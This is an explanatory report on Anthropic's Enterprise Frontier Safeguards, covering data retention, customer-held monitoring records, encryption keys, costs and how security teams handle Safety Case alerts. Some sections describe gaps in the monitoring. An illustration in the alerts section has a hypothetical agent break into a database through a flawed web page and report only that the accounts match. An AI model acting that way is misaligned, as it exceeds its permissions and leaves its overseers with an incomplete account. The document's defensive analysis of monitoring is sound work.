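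It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to these talks and how much to OpenAI. The 1 September announcement came only weeks after OpenAI's, but a consultation of that size had probably begun earlier, so competition may have affected the timing more than the design.

EFS was not ready on 1 September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers interim ZDR for their internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts those who qualify, and others can apply through a form. The usage policy and the real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the permission, including in response to misuse.

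Interim ZDR leaves a gap in monitoring because nobody keeps the conversations for later comparison, and Anthropic had argued that checking each request separately was not enough for these models. The customers who benefit include large companies whose credentials thieves want. Anthropic may reasonably consider established companies a lower risk than unknown ones, and a temporary gap may be justified to keep them as customers while it finishes EFS. Still, the decision suggests that Anthropic considers stored conversations important for safety but not essential in every case.

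The end date is uncertain because Anthropic says only that the permission is for "a limited time". In early November, AWS stated on its abuse detection page that eligible customers using Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock would have ZDR through 31 December 2026, after which AWS would store all their traffic for up to 30 days. On its data retention page, which also covers Fable 5.2, AWS offers ZDR to customers who are eligible for EFS but gives no end date.

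If the December date stands, Bedrock customers had less than six weeks between the opening of the EFS beta and the end of interim ZDR. A bank's legal and security reviews could easily take longer. A bank in that position should ask AWS which date applies to its account and check whether the model still accepts `none` as a mode.

### The rule remains the default

In early December the 30-day retention rule still applied to all six Covered Models. Customers could avoid it only through EFS or interim ZDR, and they had to be eligible for either one. Even under EFS, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explains, customers have to store the data themselves. Bonifacic's November headline, that Anthropic "softens" the policy, was therefore more accurate than Willing's September headline that Anthropic had dropped the requirement.

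A company with Legacy ZDR that relied on the September headline could therefore make a serious mistake when it sent a request to Fable 5. The request would return an error message with an instruction to enable data retention. If an engineer followed that instruction to get the software working, everything the workspace sent to the model from then on would be stored for 30 days.

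## Where do the conversations go, and who holds the keys?

Under EFS, the customer decides which people can open the stored conversations, but outside machines still read every conversation, first to respond and later to compare it with others.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic and keeps its monitoring record in Amazon S3, a file-storage service. A thief steals one of the bank's API keys and uses it to ask Fable 5.2 how to list the computers on a retailer's network.

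1. The request reaches the model. It travels over an encrypted connection, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it on arrival because Claude can't work on encrypted text. The bank's own encryption key plays no part here. Anthropic holds the text in memory while Claude answers. If the bank uses prompt caching, which saves Claude from reprocessing a long passage that many requests share, Anthropic also holds numerical representations of that passage in memory and deletes them promptly when the cache expires.

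2. Real-time classifiers check the request and the answer. Anthropic runs them and can read the text at this point. They may block or reroute the request. Under its zero-retention agreements in general, Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results.

3. The answer returns to whoever sent the request, in this case the thief.

4. Anthropic's systems write the request and the answer to the bank's S3 bucket, a container for files. This copy is the Sealed Safety Data. The bank now holds it, sets the access rules and can encrypt it with its own key. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the transfer is complete. It is unclear how long the text waits at Anthropic before the transfer and which key protects it in the meantime.

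5. Monitoring software reads the record together with the bank's other recent traffic. Anthropic operates the software and the bank has to let it decrypt the data. The signs it looks for include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and stolen credentials. In its announcement, Anthropic does not give the length of the rolling window or the place where the software runs.

6. If the thief's questions form a suspicious pattern, the software creates a Safety Case. The bank collects it from its own storage or through an API. It is unclear whether Anthropic keeps a copy of the case to supply the API, and for how long.

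7. The bank deletes the record. Customers store the data "under their own retention policies", according to The Stack, so the bank takes over the deletion that Anthropic would otherwise carry out after 30 days. A minimum period would make sense, because the software can't compare requests that the bank has already deleted, but the announcement does not set one.

Some customers' statements in Anthropic's announcement are too strong given these steps. Cognition wrote that with EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". That may describe where the record ends up, but any code that Cognition's programming agents send to Claude has to leave Cognition's systems.

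The delay before the transfer could matter to a regulator. If Anthropic holds the text in memory for a few seconds and then writes it to the bank's bucket, the arrangement fits the usual meaning of zero retention, since nothing is "at rest" with Anthropic. If it collects an hour's requests on a disk and sends them together, it is storing them, though briefly. The system also has to handle a bucket that is temporarily unavailable. It could hold the text until the bucket returns, discard it and leave a gap in the record, or refuse new requests. A bank should ask how long the delay can be and what happens if a transfer fails before it tells its regulator that Anthropic stores nothing.

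### Where the monitoring software runs

Anthropic's software could run inside the bank's cloud account, or it could fetch the stored text and analyse it on Anthropic's servers. One clue in the announcement is Anthropic's warning that customers' cloud providers will bill them for storage, reads, writes and "data egress fees". Cloud providers generally charge egress fees when data leaves their network or moves to another region, but not when a service in the same region reads it. So in at least some arrangements, the text probably leaves the network or region where the customer stores it each time the software reads it.

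This is consistent with the claim that customers keep their own data, because software can analyse text in memory and then discard it. But a company that has promised to keep data in one country needs to know where the analysis happens as well as where the bucket is. This is less of a worry on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, because the whole data flow stays with the cloud provider, although data could still cross from one region to another.

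The customer can check some of this for itself. EFS customers configure their own audit logging, and cloud storage services can record which account opened which file and when. If the bank's log shows that the software never opens a file more than two weeks old, the window is probably about two weeks long. But it could be longer if the software reads each conversation once and keeps a score or an embedding for later comparison, which Anthropic has not ruled out in its announcement. The log also can't record what happens to the text in memory after the software has opened the file. This is still an improvement on the June rule, under which the bank would have relied on Anthropic's logs of Anthropic's own storage.

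### What the customer's key controls

Cloud storage services usually encrypt each file with a data key and then encrypt that data key with a master key, which stays inside the cloud provider's key service. A customer-managed key is a master key whose permissions the customer sets. To open a stored conversation, the monitoring software must have the key service decrypt the file's data key, and the service first checks whether the customer's permissions allow it. EFS supports the ordinary storage services of Amazon and Google, so it probably works in much the same way.

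The cloud provider holds the key, and the customer controls its use. The customer has to let the monitoring software use the key, or EFS could not detect anything. Controlling the key gives the customer a log of each use and a way to stop the software from reading the conversations later, but until then the software can read them.

The bank could withdraw access in two ways. If it removes only the software's permission, cross-request monitoring stops but the bank's security team can still read the record. If it disables the key, nobody, including the bank's own investigators, can read the record until the bank enables the key again. Deleting the key would make the record permanently unreadable, so Amazon waits at least seven days before deleting one.

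These actions don't erase existing Safety Cases, classifier results or anything the software derived from earlier readings. They also don't stop Claude from reading new requests, because the model receives those before they are stored.

It is less clear whether the bank could keep using Fable 5.2 after withdrawing its key. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its API retention page covers this case. If access continued, any EFS customer could get zero retention without monitoring by switching off its key, an arrangement Anthropic normally refuses for these models. Anthropic and AWS already reject requests from accounts without the required retention setting. They would probably end up rejecting requests from accounts with a broken EFS connection too, perhaps after a grace period.

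If Anthropic ends access as soon as the software can't read the record, an employee who mistypes a permission could halt every program the bank runs on Claude. But if Anthropic lets access continue for a day, an intruder with administrator rights could cut off the monitor and then work unobserved for that day. A short grace period with an immediate alert to the bank seems the best compromise, but customers would have to confirm that EFS works this way.

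Deleting only older conversations has a milder effect than withdrawing the key, because the monitor still works, but on a shorter history. In the earlier numerical example, a shorter window reduced the chance of detection from 82% to 14%, so a bank that deletes everything after two days for privacy reasons could lose much of the benefit. Anthropic could detect large gaps without keeping any text, for instance by comparing the number of requests it billed with the number in the bucket, but its announcement doesn't mention such a check.

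### Are the three options still separate?

In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed encryption keys and fully automated review as "each opt-in", so a customer could enable only those it needed. A bank could use its own storage to avoid adding Anthropic as a data vendor, its own key to end access whenever it chose, and fully automated review to prevent Anthropic's employees from reading its documents.

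In the beta, using your own encryption key appears to be a separate choice from storing the data yourself. Anthropic says on its retention page that one API feature stops working with Covered Models if an EFS ZDR customer adds its own key, which implies that some EFS ZDR customers don't have one. A customer without its own key would presumably rely on the cloud provider's default encryption but still set the access rules for its bucket. Anthropic also offers customer-managed keys to eligible organisations whose data stays in ordinary 30-day storage.

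Human review also has its own setting, Anthropic Human Review. The retention page refers to restrictions that apply under EFS ZDR "or with Anthropic Human Review off", which suggests that some customers can turn review off and leave the data with Anthropic. That might be enough for a law firm concerned only with who reads its documents, though the firm would still have to list Anthropic as a holder of them.

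In the beta, customer-owned storage and automated review seem to be available only together. EFS ZDR by definition sends the monitoring data to the customer's storage, and Pogorelec writes that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud provider's staff can review the content. A small company without a security team might prefer to hold the data and let Anthropic's analysts investigate alarms. September's wording would have allowed this, but the beta probably doesn't.

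### Differences between the platforms

Anthropic promised in September that the controls would work the same way whether customers bought Claude directly or through a cloud partner. The main difference in the beta is who operates the safeguards. The table combines Pogorelec's account of the beta with Anthropic's September promises about storage. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from who processes the data and whose cloud the customer uses.

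| Platform | Who runs the safeguards | Customer's storage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, bought directly | Anthropic | Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage | Beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Probably Amazon S3 | Beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Amazon S3 | Beta, though AWS's own November pages describe customer storage only as a plan |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Probably Anthropic | Probably Google Cloud Storage | Beta |
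| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google Cloud Storage | Beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Probably Anthropic | Azure Blob Storage (promised) | Coming soon |

When a cloud provider runs the safeguards, a bank that already trusts Amazon with its files does not have to let Anthropic's systems read them, but it must trust Amazon to run the monitoring as well as Anthropic would. Anthropic has presumably supplied the detection methods, since AWS (2026) describes EFS as built "in partnership between AWS and Anthropic". It is unclear how quickly improvements to those methods would reach all three operators.

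#### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock customers should check which arrangement they have. In early November, AWS wrote that the EFS programme "plans to enable" customer-managed keys and a "bring your own bucket" option. Three weeks later, Pogorelec listed Bedrock among the beta's platforms. But when the beta opened, AWS's data retention page covered only how customers who qualify for EFS get zero retention. AWS approves them one account and one model at a time and adds `none` to the retention modes that the model accepts.

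An account whose retention mode is `none` may be on interim ZDR instead of EFS, in which case there is no record for anyone to monitor. A bank can tell which one it has by looking for new files in its bucket. It has to check each region, because the retention mode applies only in the region where the customer set it.

Interim ZDR may end at the same time for customers of Claude Platform on AWS. In its launch post for Fable 5.1, AWS offered zero retention on both platforms, for internal use, through 31 December 2026. It also promised that customers would be able to keep prompts and outputs in their own AWS account, under their own keys, "later this year", so it evidently intended that option to be available by the time zero retention ended.

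Bedrock also has different rules for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved organisations, such as penetration-testing firms, access to Claude with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic requires Bedrock customers to join EFS for this access, while customers on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry can apply without joining EFS once they have linked their project or subscription.

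#### Google Cloud

Under ordinary retention, Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for all versions of Fable and Mythos and keeps them for up to 30 days, according to its *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. The logs stay in the region the customer chose, but customer-managed keys do not protect them, and authorised Google employees may assess prompts that software has flagged. A customer using the Google-managed version of EFS would have its own key and exclude those employees from assessing flagged prompts.

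On the same page, Google Cloud tells customers that, to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they "must enable sharing this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring". But Anthropic's article on the retention rule says the data stays in Google's cloud. The sharing requirement names only the version 5 models and may be left over from June, but a customer with a strict disclosure rule should get written clarification.

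Google uses a related arrangement for one of its models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It stores the monitoring logs "inside the customer's environment" for up to 30 days and, for customers with a negotiated master agreement, allows no human review. Google Cloud considers this to meet zero-retention standards, even though the logs are not encrypted with the customer's own keys. EFS goes further by letting the customer control the key. In both cases, "zero data retention" now means only that the provider does not hold the conversations, even if they are stored elsewhere. Companies whose contracts promise their own clients that conversations disappear immediately can't assume that either arrangement lets them keep that promise.

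### What September promised and the beta leaves out

In September, Anthropic listed seven places where EFS would work: Claude Code, Claude Enterprise, the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. For the beta, Pogorelec lists the Claude Platform and the Amazon and Google services. Support for Foundry and Azure Blob Storage is still to come, so a company that keeps all its files with Microsoft would currently have to open a storage account with Amazon or Google to use EFS.

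EFS probably covers only some uses of Claude Code. When developers use Claude Code with an API key, Anthropic applies the data rules of the workspace it runs in. When they use it through Bedrock or Google Cloud, it follows the settings on that platform. A bank's engineers could therefore probably use Claude Code under EFS through any of those routes. Claude Code on an Enterprise plan has a separate zero-retention agreement, and Pogorelec's account does not list that plan among the beta's platforms.

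The ordinary chat application on Claude Enterprise has no zero-retention option and is further from getting EFS. If EFS reaches Claude Enterprise as promised, these users could for the first time use the chat application while their employer, not Anthropic, holds the monitoring record. For now, a bank that wants this protection has to give its analysts a chat window built on the API.

Even for the API, Anthropic's published list of features that work under EFS ZDR covers only requests sent to api.anthropic.com, so customers of Claude Platform on AWS or the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud can't rely on it. When AWS announced Fable 5.1 for GovCloud, its separate US cloud for government work, it said EFS "will let eligible customers use Covered Models" but gave no date for GovCloud.

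## What must a company set up, pay for and give up?

A company has to apply for EFS through a form on Anthropic's page *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. The form collects the details Anthropic needs to confirm eligibility, but completing it doesn't guarantee access, and the page gives no eligibility criteria. EFS is meant for organisations whose obligations make it hard to leave data with Anthropic, so a bank has a stronger case than a software firm that would merely prefer not to leave its data there.

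### Setting it up

Anthropic documents some of these steps. The storage details are inferred from how EFS works, so a company should check them against the instructions it receives when it qualifies.

1. Choose the workspaces. Anthropic refers to "a workspace on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards", so a company can apparently use EFS in some workspaces and not in others. A new workspace is the safest place to start, because existing programs carry on under their old settings during testing.

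2. Create the storage. The bucket should probably hold nothing else, since anyone who can read it can read every prompt from the workspace. Whoever operates the safeguards needs permission to write conversations to the bucket and read them back, but doesn't need access to the rest of the company's cloud account.

3. Add an encryption key, if the company wants its own. This step is the hardest to undo.

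4. Wait. EFS ZDR applies only once the setup "takes effect", so the company should keep confidential material out of the workspace until then.

5. Check that it works. Someone sends Fable 5.2 a harmless prompt, then looks for the conversation in the bucket and for the monitoring software's visit in the access log. An answer from the model isn't enough.

#### Adding a key

Customers can keep their encryption key with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, an administrator first writes a policy that lets Anthropic encrypt and decrypt with the key only for requests that carry the customer's organisation ID. The administrator then creates the key, pastes its address into the Claude Console (the website where customers manage their accounts), clicks "Verify" and attaches the key to a workspace.

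The policy has to name Anthropic's account at Amazon. Anthropic tells customers to copy that name only from the published instructions, not from an email or chat message. An attacker who persuaded an administrator to paste in a different account could gain the right to decrypt with the key. The security team should know when setup is happening, because each check of the key adds four access-denied errors to Amazon's log, which could look like an attempted break-in.

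According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, the customer can't remove or replace a key after attaching it, but can rotate it (renew the secret value inside it). The key protects only data written after it takes effect. If the customer disables the key, Anthropic can still decrypt data for up to about an hour.

The instructions for setting up a key could mislead companies with Legacy ZDR. The key is for data that Anthropic stores, and the steps for a Legacy ZDR customer include selecting "Standard data retention" for the workspace and accepting the terms. A bank that followed only these steps would leave its conversations with Anthropic for 30 days, encrypted under the bank's key, and would not be using EFS. Anthropic also writes that a workspace with a key "must retain data", yet it offers the same kind of key to EFS ZDR customers, and it isn't clear how both can be true.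 A bank should follow its EFS instructions first, and ask whether this key also protects the bucket or whether the bucket must be encrypted separately.

### Which arrangement suits which company?

A company with Legacy ZDR can choose a different arrangement for each workspace, according to the data in it.

Turning on 30-day retention in a separate workspace is the quickest way to start using a Fable model. An administrator opens the data retention page in the Console, selects the workspace, chooses standard retention, saves and accepts the terms. The company doesn't need to apply, and features such as batch processing keep working. It can then test whether Fable 5.2 is worth the trouble of EFS before its lawyers spend weeks on the question. This setup is a good choice for published documents, invented test data or code the company has already made public. The workspace should contain nothing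 else, because Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention in any workspace that can reach a Covered Model. Work on older models there would probably lose zero retention too.

Interim ZDR requires the least work for a company that Anthropic or its cloud provider has approved, because the company has no bucket to build and no alerts to answer. It makes sense while the company reviews EFS. But it is temporary, and on Amazon's platforms it may end on 31 December, so it suits a bank only for processes that can be moved to another model within a few days.

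EFS suits a company that wants to use Fable on confidential material for the long term and has people who can investigate alerts. It is also the main route for anyone who needs Mythos with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic offers Mythos under EFS ZDR but not under interim ZDR.

Staying with Opus 5.5 is the best choice where Fable's extra ability would make little difference, or where nobody has time to manage the bucket and the alerts. It suits privileged legal work, for example, because even a record in the firm's own storage is one more copy to protect and perhaps to produce in a lawsuit. But this option depends on future Opus models staying off the Covered Models list.

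Companies with zero retention for Claude Code on an Enterprise plan are unlikely to leave it by accident. If such an organisation isn't allowed to use Fable, Anthropic hides or disables the models in the menu and rejects requests for them on its servers. An engineer there who asks Claude Code for the "best" model gets Opus.

### What stops working

Most features an agent needs still work under EFS ZDR. Claude can read long documents, use a browser or a command line on the customer's machines, and save notes in storage that the customer controls. The difficulties come from features that store data on Anthropic's servers.

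| Feature | What it does | Under EFS ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Batch API | Accepts a large set of requests and returns the answers later | Refuses new batches |
| Claude Managed Agents | Runs an agent for the customer and saves its sessions | Anthropic's service runs no sessions |
| Structured outputs | Makes Claude answer in a fixed format that other software can read | Turned off for Covered Models if the customer adds its own key |
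| Code execution | Runs code that Claude writes, on Anthropic's servers | Not covered; Anthropic keeps the data for up to 30 days |
| Files API | Stores uploaded files so that later requests can use them | Not covered; files stay until someone deletes them or they expire |
| MCP connector | Connects Claude to outside tools and data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol | Not covered; Anthropic's standard retention policy applies |
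| Agent Skills | Gives Claude saved instructions and files for particular kinds of task | Not covered; the standard policy applies |

The first three are inconvenient but safe, because a program that depends on them fails visibly. A bank that summarises 200,000 contracts overnight would have to send them one at a time instead of in a batch. It could run its agents on its own servers instead of Anthropic's.

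Losing structured outputs could make Claude's answers harder to use in other software. Suppose a bank uses Claude to get the date, amount and counterparty of each trade and writes the answers to a database. Without a guaranteed format, an occasional answer will have a missing field or an extra sentence, and the bank's software will have to catch the error and resend the request. The loss may extend to "strict" tool use, in which Claude's instructions to other programs have to match a set format, because Anthropic builds it on the same machinery. A company that relies heavily on either feature should test both before it attaches a key that it can't remove.

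If the customer doesn't use its own key, structured outputs work, but Anthropic stores the description of the format for up to 24 hours after its last use. That description includes field names but no prompts or answers. A bank working on a secret takeover therefore shouldn't name a field after the target.

#### Data that leaves the arrangement unnoticed

The other four features in the table are riskier because they may appear to work normally. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block them. Each feature's own retention policy applies to any data it handles, even in an organisation with EFS ZDR.

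For example, if an engineer at the bank uploads a confidential loan agreement through the Files API, the request can succeed without a warning. Anthropic then keeps the agreement until somebody deletes it or it expires, which could be much longer than the 30 days the bank joined EFS to avoid. The engineer could instead have sent the document as a PDF inside the prompt, which EFS ZDR covers.

Web search is easier to get wrong. Anthropic lists its search and page-fetching tools as eligible, but versions from February 2026 onwards filter results by running code on Anthropic's servers, and code execution isn't covered. The customer has to turn the filtering off with a setting in each request, and a developer who checked only the list of eligible features would miss this.

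Anthropic already blocks such features for healthcare customers. When an organisation set up for US health records tries to use code execution, the API returns an error that names the feature. EFS customers would benefit from the same protection, at least as an option. Until they have it, a company can send all its requests through its own gateway, a program that rejects any request using a feature the company has banned.

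A gateway also helps with web applications. Anthropic doesn't accept requests directly from a browser if the organisation has a ZDR arrangement or has attached a first key obtained through EFS, so these applications have to go through the company's own server anyway.

No gateway can stop an employee from using the wrong account. Anthropic notes in its Claude Code instructions that zero retention doesn't cover a developer who signs in with a personal account or uses another organisation's API key. Administrators can restrict Claude Code sign-ins to the company's own organisation. Legacy ZDR also doesn't cover anything staff type into the Console's playground, a page for trying out prompts. Companies should assume that EFS doesn't cover it either unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

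### What it costs

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and the controls don't change API prices or rate limits, so the only direct cost is the cloud provider's bill.

A hypothetical company shows the scale of these costs. It uses 10 billion tokens a month. A token is the unit of text by which Anthropic charges, and is often part of a word. At about four bytes per token, that is 40 gigabytes (GB) of text. The company sends a million requests and keeps each one in a separate file for a month. The monitoring software reads each file once. All the prices are assumed round numbers, and the token price is an average across prompts and responses.

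| Item | Assumed price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $5 per million | $50,000 |
| Storage | $0.025 per GB | $1.00 |
| Writes | $0.005 per 1,000 | $5.00 |
| Reads | $0.0005 per 1,000 | $0.50 |
| Egress | $0.10 per GB | $4.00 |

The cloud bill comes to $10.50, about 0.02% of the price of the tokens. If every cloud price were ten times higher, the total would be about $105. If the software reread a full 30-day window of the record every day, it would read each file 30 times and the total would rise to about $141, most of it for egress.

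Agents can increase the volume far more, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 100-step job produces 200,000 tokens of new text but sends about 10 million, roughly 50 times as much. A company that expected to store 40 GB based on the new text alone could end up with about 2,000 GB if EFS saves every request in full. Storage would then cost about $50 a month and each complete reading about $200 in egress, so reading everything daily could cost about $6,000 a month. The token bill would also be higher because customers pay for text they resend, though prompt caching reduces that cost. A company that estimates storage from the token count on its invoice has already included the resent text.

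Screenshots and scanned pages also use many more bytes per token than plain text. A company whose agents work mainly from screenshots should measure a week of real traffic before it sets a budget.

Losing the Batch API may cost more than the storage. Anthropic has long sold batch processing at half price. If the company in the example had been sending 40% of its tokens in batches at that discount, moving them to ordinary requests would add $10,000 a month. It could avoid some of that cost by leaving batches of non-confidential material in a workspace with 30-day retention.

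Staff time is likely to be the largest cost for most companies that don't use batches. If six people with an average cost of $150,000 a year each spend two weeks on the legal review, storage, key and testing, setup costs about $35,000. At the same rate, four hours a week on alerts and maintenance costs $1,250 a month, more than a hundred times the basic cloud bill. The actual hours depend mostly on how many false alarms EFS produces.

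## What does an alert contain, and what does a security team do with it?

EFS alerts a company's security team to a suspicious pattern by creating a Safety Case, which contains none of the conversation behind the pattern. To find out what happened, someone has to open the company's own record.

### What triggers a Safety Case

In its announcement, Anthropic names two triggers: efforts to build cyber or biological weapons, and evidence that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials. Pogorelec adds agents that overstep their users' intentions. Anthropic introduces its list with "including", so there may be other triggers. Fraud is a plausible one, since Anthropic mentions it as a typical form of abuse, but the company doesn't say whether EFS looks for it.

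Different alerts need people with different expertise. Security teams routinely handle stolen keys. At a drug company, an alert about biology needs a scientist who can tell vaccine research from weapons work. An alert about an agent needs the engineers who run that agent. A company should choose these people before the first alert arrives, because they will also need permission to read the conversations.

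### Getting the alert into a SIEM

The company has to fetch each Safety Case from its own storage or through the API before its SIEM can use it. The company can run a program that checks for new cases, or set its storage service to send a notification when a new file appears. A program that checks only once a day could delay an alert by almost a day.

Customers can already send other Claude activity to security software through Anthropic's Compliance API. Claude Enterprise customers can connect it to a supported security platform themselves, while Claude Platform customers have to ask their Anthropic sales team. The security company CrowdStrike describes one such connection in *New Claude Integration Brings Audit Data into the Falcon Platform*. When its software detects unusual file uploads, it automatically opens a case and adds details about the user.

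Doing the same with Safety Cases would save time. Before an analyst opens one, the SIEM could look up who owns the API key, when that person usually works and whether a security test is under way. The existing connections may not accept Safety Cases, so a company may have to write its own.

Companies that use Amazon Bedrock should also monitor the email address on their AWS account, because AWS sends its ordinary enquiries about possible abuse there and may suspend customers who don't answer. At a large bank, that address may belong to someone in purchasing who doesn't know about EFS.

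### Finding the conversation

A Safety Case has to include information that lets the analyst find the relevant conversations. The Claude API gives every response a unique request ID, so a list of these IDs would be the obvious choice, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how cases are matched to conversations.

The more precise this pointer is, the fewer requests the analyst has to search. A company that sends a million requests a month sends about 1,400 an hour. If a case gave only a workspace and a three-hour period, the analyst would have to search about 4,200 requests.

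An agent's activity is a little easier to read because the agent resends the conversation with each request, so the last request often contains nearly everything that came before it. An analyst can start there, but also has to open earlier requests if the agent shortened its history to save space.

The customer decides who may read the record. Stripe, for example, said in Anthropic's announcement that it would have "access and review governed by Stripe's security controls". A bank can show the alerts to its whole monitoring team and to a contractor who watches the SIEM overnight, but let only a handful of people read the conversations themselves.

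Even those people may be the wrong people to read some conversations. An analyst who opens a memo about an unannounced corporate takeover learns inside information, and a law firm may have to keep staff who work for one client from seeing another client's papers. A possible suspect also shouldn't review the conversation. Cloud administrators can often give themselves access to a storage bucket, so someone outside their team should check the access log.

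### What customers still need to find out

AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* shows what a documented alert looks like. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, examines the logs of Bedrock and another Amazon AI service. Each alert gives the type of threat and the account that called the model. A bank that uses Bedrock could run GuardDuty alongside EFS.

Elastic, which makes SIEM software, publishes more detail about its alerts. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* describes a rule that detects users who repeatedly call a model without the company's content filters. The rule has medium severity and a risk score of 47. It runs every ten minutes, searches the previous hour and raises at most 100 alerts per run.

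Anthropic's announcement and API retention page give no such details for Safety Cases. The instructions that Anthropic sends to eligible customers may do so, and a security team should look for answers to these questions:

- Which fields does a case contain? The team needs at least the API key or user, the time and a way to find the conversations.
- Does it have a severity level? Without one, a possible bioweapon and a carelessly shared password would join the same queue.
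- How soon does it arrive? A stolen key can do a lot of damage in a day.
- Does it give the reason for the flag? "Suspicious activity" would leave the analyst to work out what the software noticed.
- Does one campaign produce one case or many? A thief who opens 40 sessions could otherwise create 40 separate investigations.

A detailed reason would speed up the security team's work but could disclose the prompt contents that the alert is supposed to leave out. If the reason given were that an employee had asked about weaknesses in a named company's payment system, everyone with access to the SIEM would learn roughly what the prompt contained. A fixed list of reasons, such as "key used in an unusual way" or "repeated attempts after refusal", would be a good compromise.

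### An illustration: a leaked key at night

This case is invented. It assumes that the Safety Case names the API key, the period and the requests concerned.

A bank uses one API key for a program that rewrites old code overnight. An engineer accidentally publishes the key along with some code, and a thief finds it. Between 1:10 and 3:50 on a Tuesday morning, the thief uses the key to send 38 questions to Fable 5.2 about a retailer's network, such as which computers are reachable from the internet and what software they run. This is reconnaissance, in which an attacker studies a target before breaking in. The real-time classifiers let the questions through because each resembles routine network administration. At 7:30 a Safety Case appears in the bank's SIEM.

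The analyst on duty first checks who owns the key and whether the bank has scheduled a security test. It hasn't. The hour is only a weak clue, because this key is always used at night. The log of the bank's gateway is a much better one. The bank's own programs send all their requests through the gateway, but the 38 requests are in the bucket and not in the gateway's log, so they must have come from somewhere else.

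The analyst disables the key immediately, before anyone has read the conversations. If the alert is false, the bank loses at most a night of code rewriting. If the key ran customer payments, it might be better to spend ten minutes reading the conversations first.

Next, a colleague with access to the bucket retrieves the 38 conversations and a normal night's traffic for comparison. The colleague copies both to a folder exempt from the bank's deletion schedule so that the evidence isn't deleted during the investigation. The storage log records who opened the files.

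The normal traffic consists of old code and test results, while the 38 questions concern a retailer that has no business with the bank. The code team's manager confirms that nobody on the team asked those questions. If the analyst suspected an employee, it would be wiser to check other records before asking the team. Here the evidence is clear, and the analyst confirms the misuse.

The bank then deletes the old key, gives the program a new one and replaces every other password or key that was in the published code. On Bedrock, the thief might have stolen an Amazon credential that gives access to more than Claude. AWS advises customers in that situation to review the model calls linked to the credential's identity and restrict model access to the people and programs that need it. It also suggests budget alarms, which can catch a thief who runs up a large bill.

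The team now investigates other systems. Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User*, which reproduces Elastic's rule, tells investigators to check whether the attacker has moved on to other services and to find out how the attacker got in. The stolen Claude key can't open the bank's databases or its bucket, but it may let the thief use files that the bank uploaded to Claude in the same workspace, so the team checks for those. It also searches the bucket for other requests that bypassed the gateway. The earliest was made on the previous Friday, so the thief has had the key for at least four days.

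The bank's lawyers decide whom to notify. The retailer should hear quickly, because an attack may follow and Claude's answers will show the retailer which weaknesses the thief knows about. The thief apparently reached no personal data covered by the GDPR. If the thief had, the bank would generally have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data-protection authority. The bank also reports to Anthropic, as Abdullahi says security teams do under EFS. The report could help other companies if the thief holds their keys too.

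Finally, the team records its decision, the evidence and the names of everyone who read the conversations. It also adds a rule to the SIEM that raises an alert whenever a request reaches the bucket without passing through the gateway. That rule would have exposed the thief on Friday without analysing any text.

### Similar alerts with different causes

An authorised penetration test, in which specialists attack a company's systems with its permission, could produce almost the same 38 questions. The analyst might not be able to tell the tester from the thief by the conversations alone, but can check them against the bank's test plan, which lists names, dates and target systems. The analyst should also call the manager who ordered the test rather than ask the account's user, because a thief using the tester's account would also say it was a test. If everything matches, the analyst clears the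 case. If the tester was asking about the retailer, which is outside the test's limits, the case stays open.

Unlike reviewers at Anthropic, the bank's staff can check the bank's test plan. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for security firms, and an outside reviewer could be fooled in the same way. The bank still shouldn't set its SIEM to ignore testers' accounts, because that would give thieves a good reason to steal them.

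An agent that exceeds its permissions needs a different response. Suppose an employee tells an agent to reconcile two sets of accounts. The agent doesn't have permission to read one of the databases it needs, so it exploits a flaw in an internal web page to get in and finishes the job. No one stole the agent's key, and the employee did nothing wrong. Revoking the key would stop this agent, but another could still exploit the same flaw.

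The team instead has to stop the agent, fix the web page and find out what the agent read or changed. The agent may report only that the accounts match, so the useful evidence is in the commands it ran. The team should also search the record for other agents that used the same page, since agents with similar instructions may have found the same way in. It should review the employee's instruction too. "Get this done whatever it takes" doesn't authorise a break-in, but the bank may want to avoid that wording in future prompts.

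### How many alerts would be false?

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's staff and programs have a million sessions with Claude in a month, that 20 of them are malicious, and that EFS detects 80% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.01% of the innocent ones.

The security team receives 16 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about one alert in seven is real. The software misses four malicious sessions. The first ten alerts have roughly a one-in-five chance of all being false. If they are, the team might stop taking the system seriously. If each alert takes half an hour, the team spends 58 hours a month on them, which costs about $4,200 at the salaries in the earlier cost example.

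A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is also hard to achieve. Brown and colleagues allowed their standard monitor a 5% rate in one test, which would produce about 50,000 false alarms over the same million sessions.

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| The software detects all 20 malicious sessions | 20 | 100 | 17% |
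| The bank recognises 60 of the false alerts as planned security tests | 16 | 40 | 29% |
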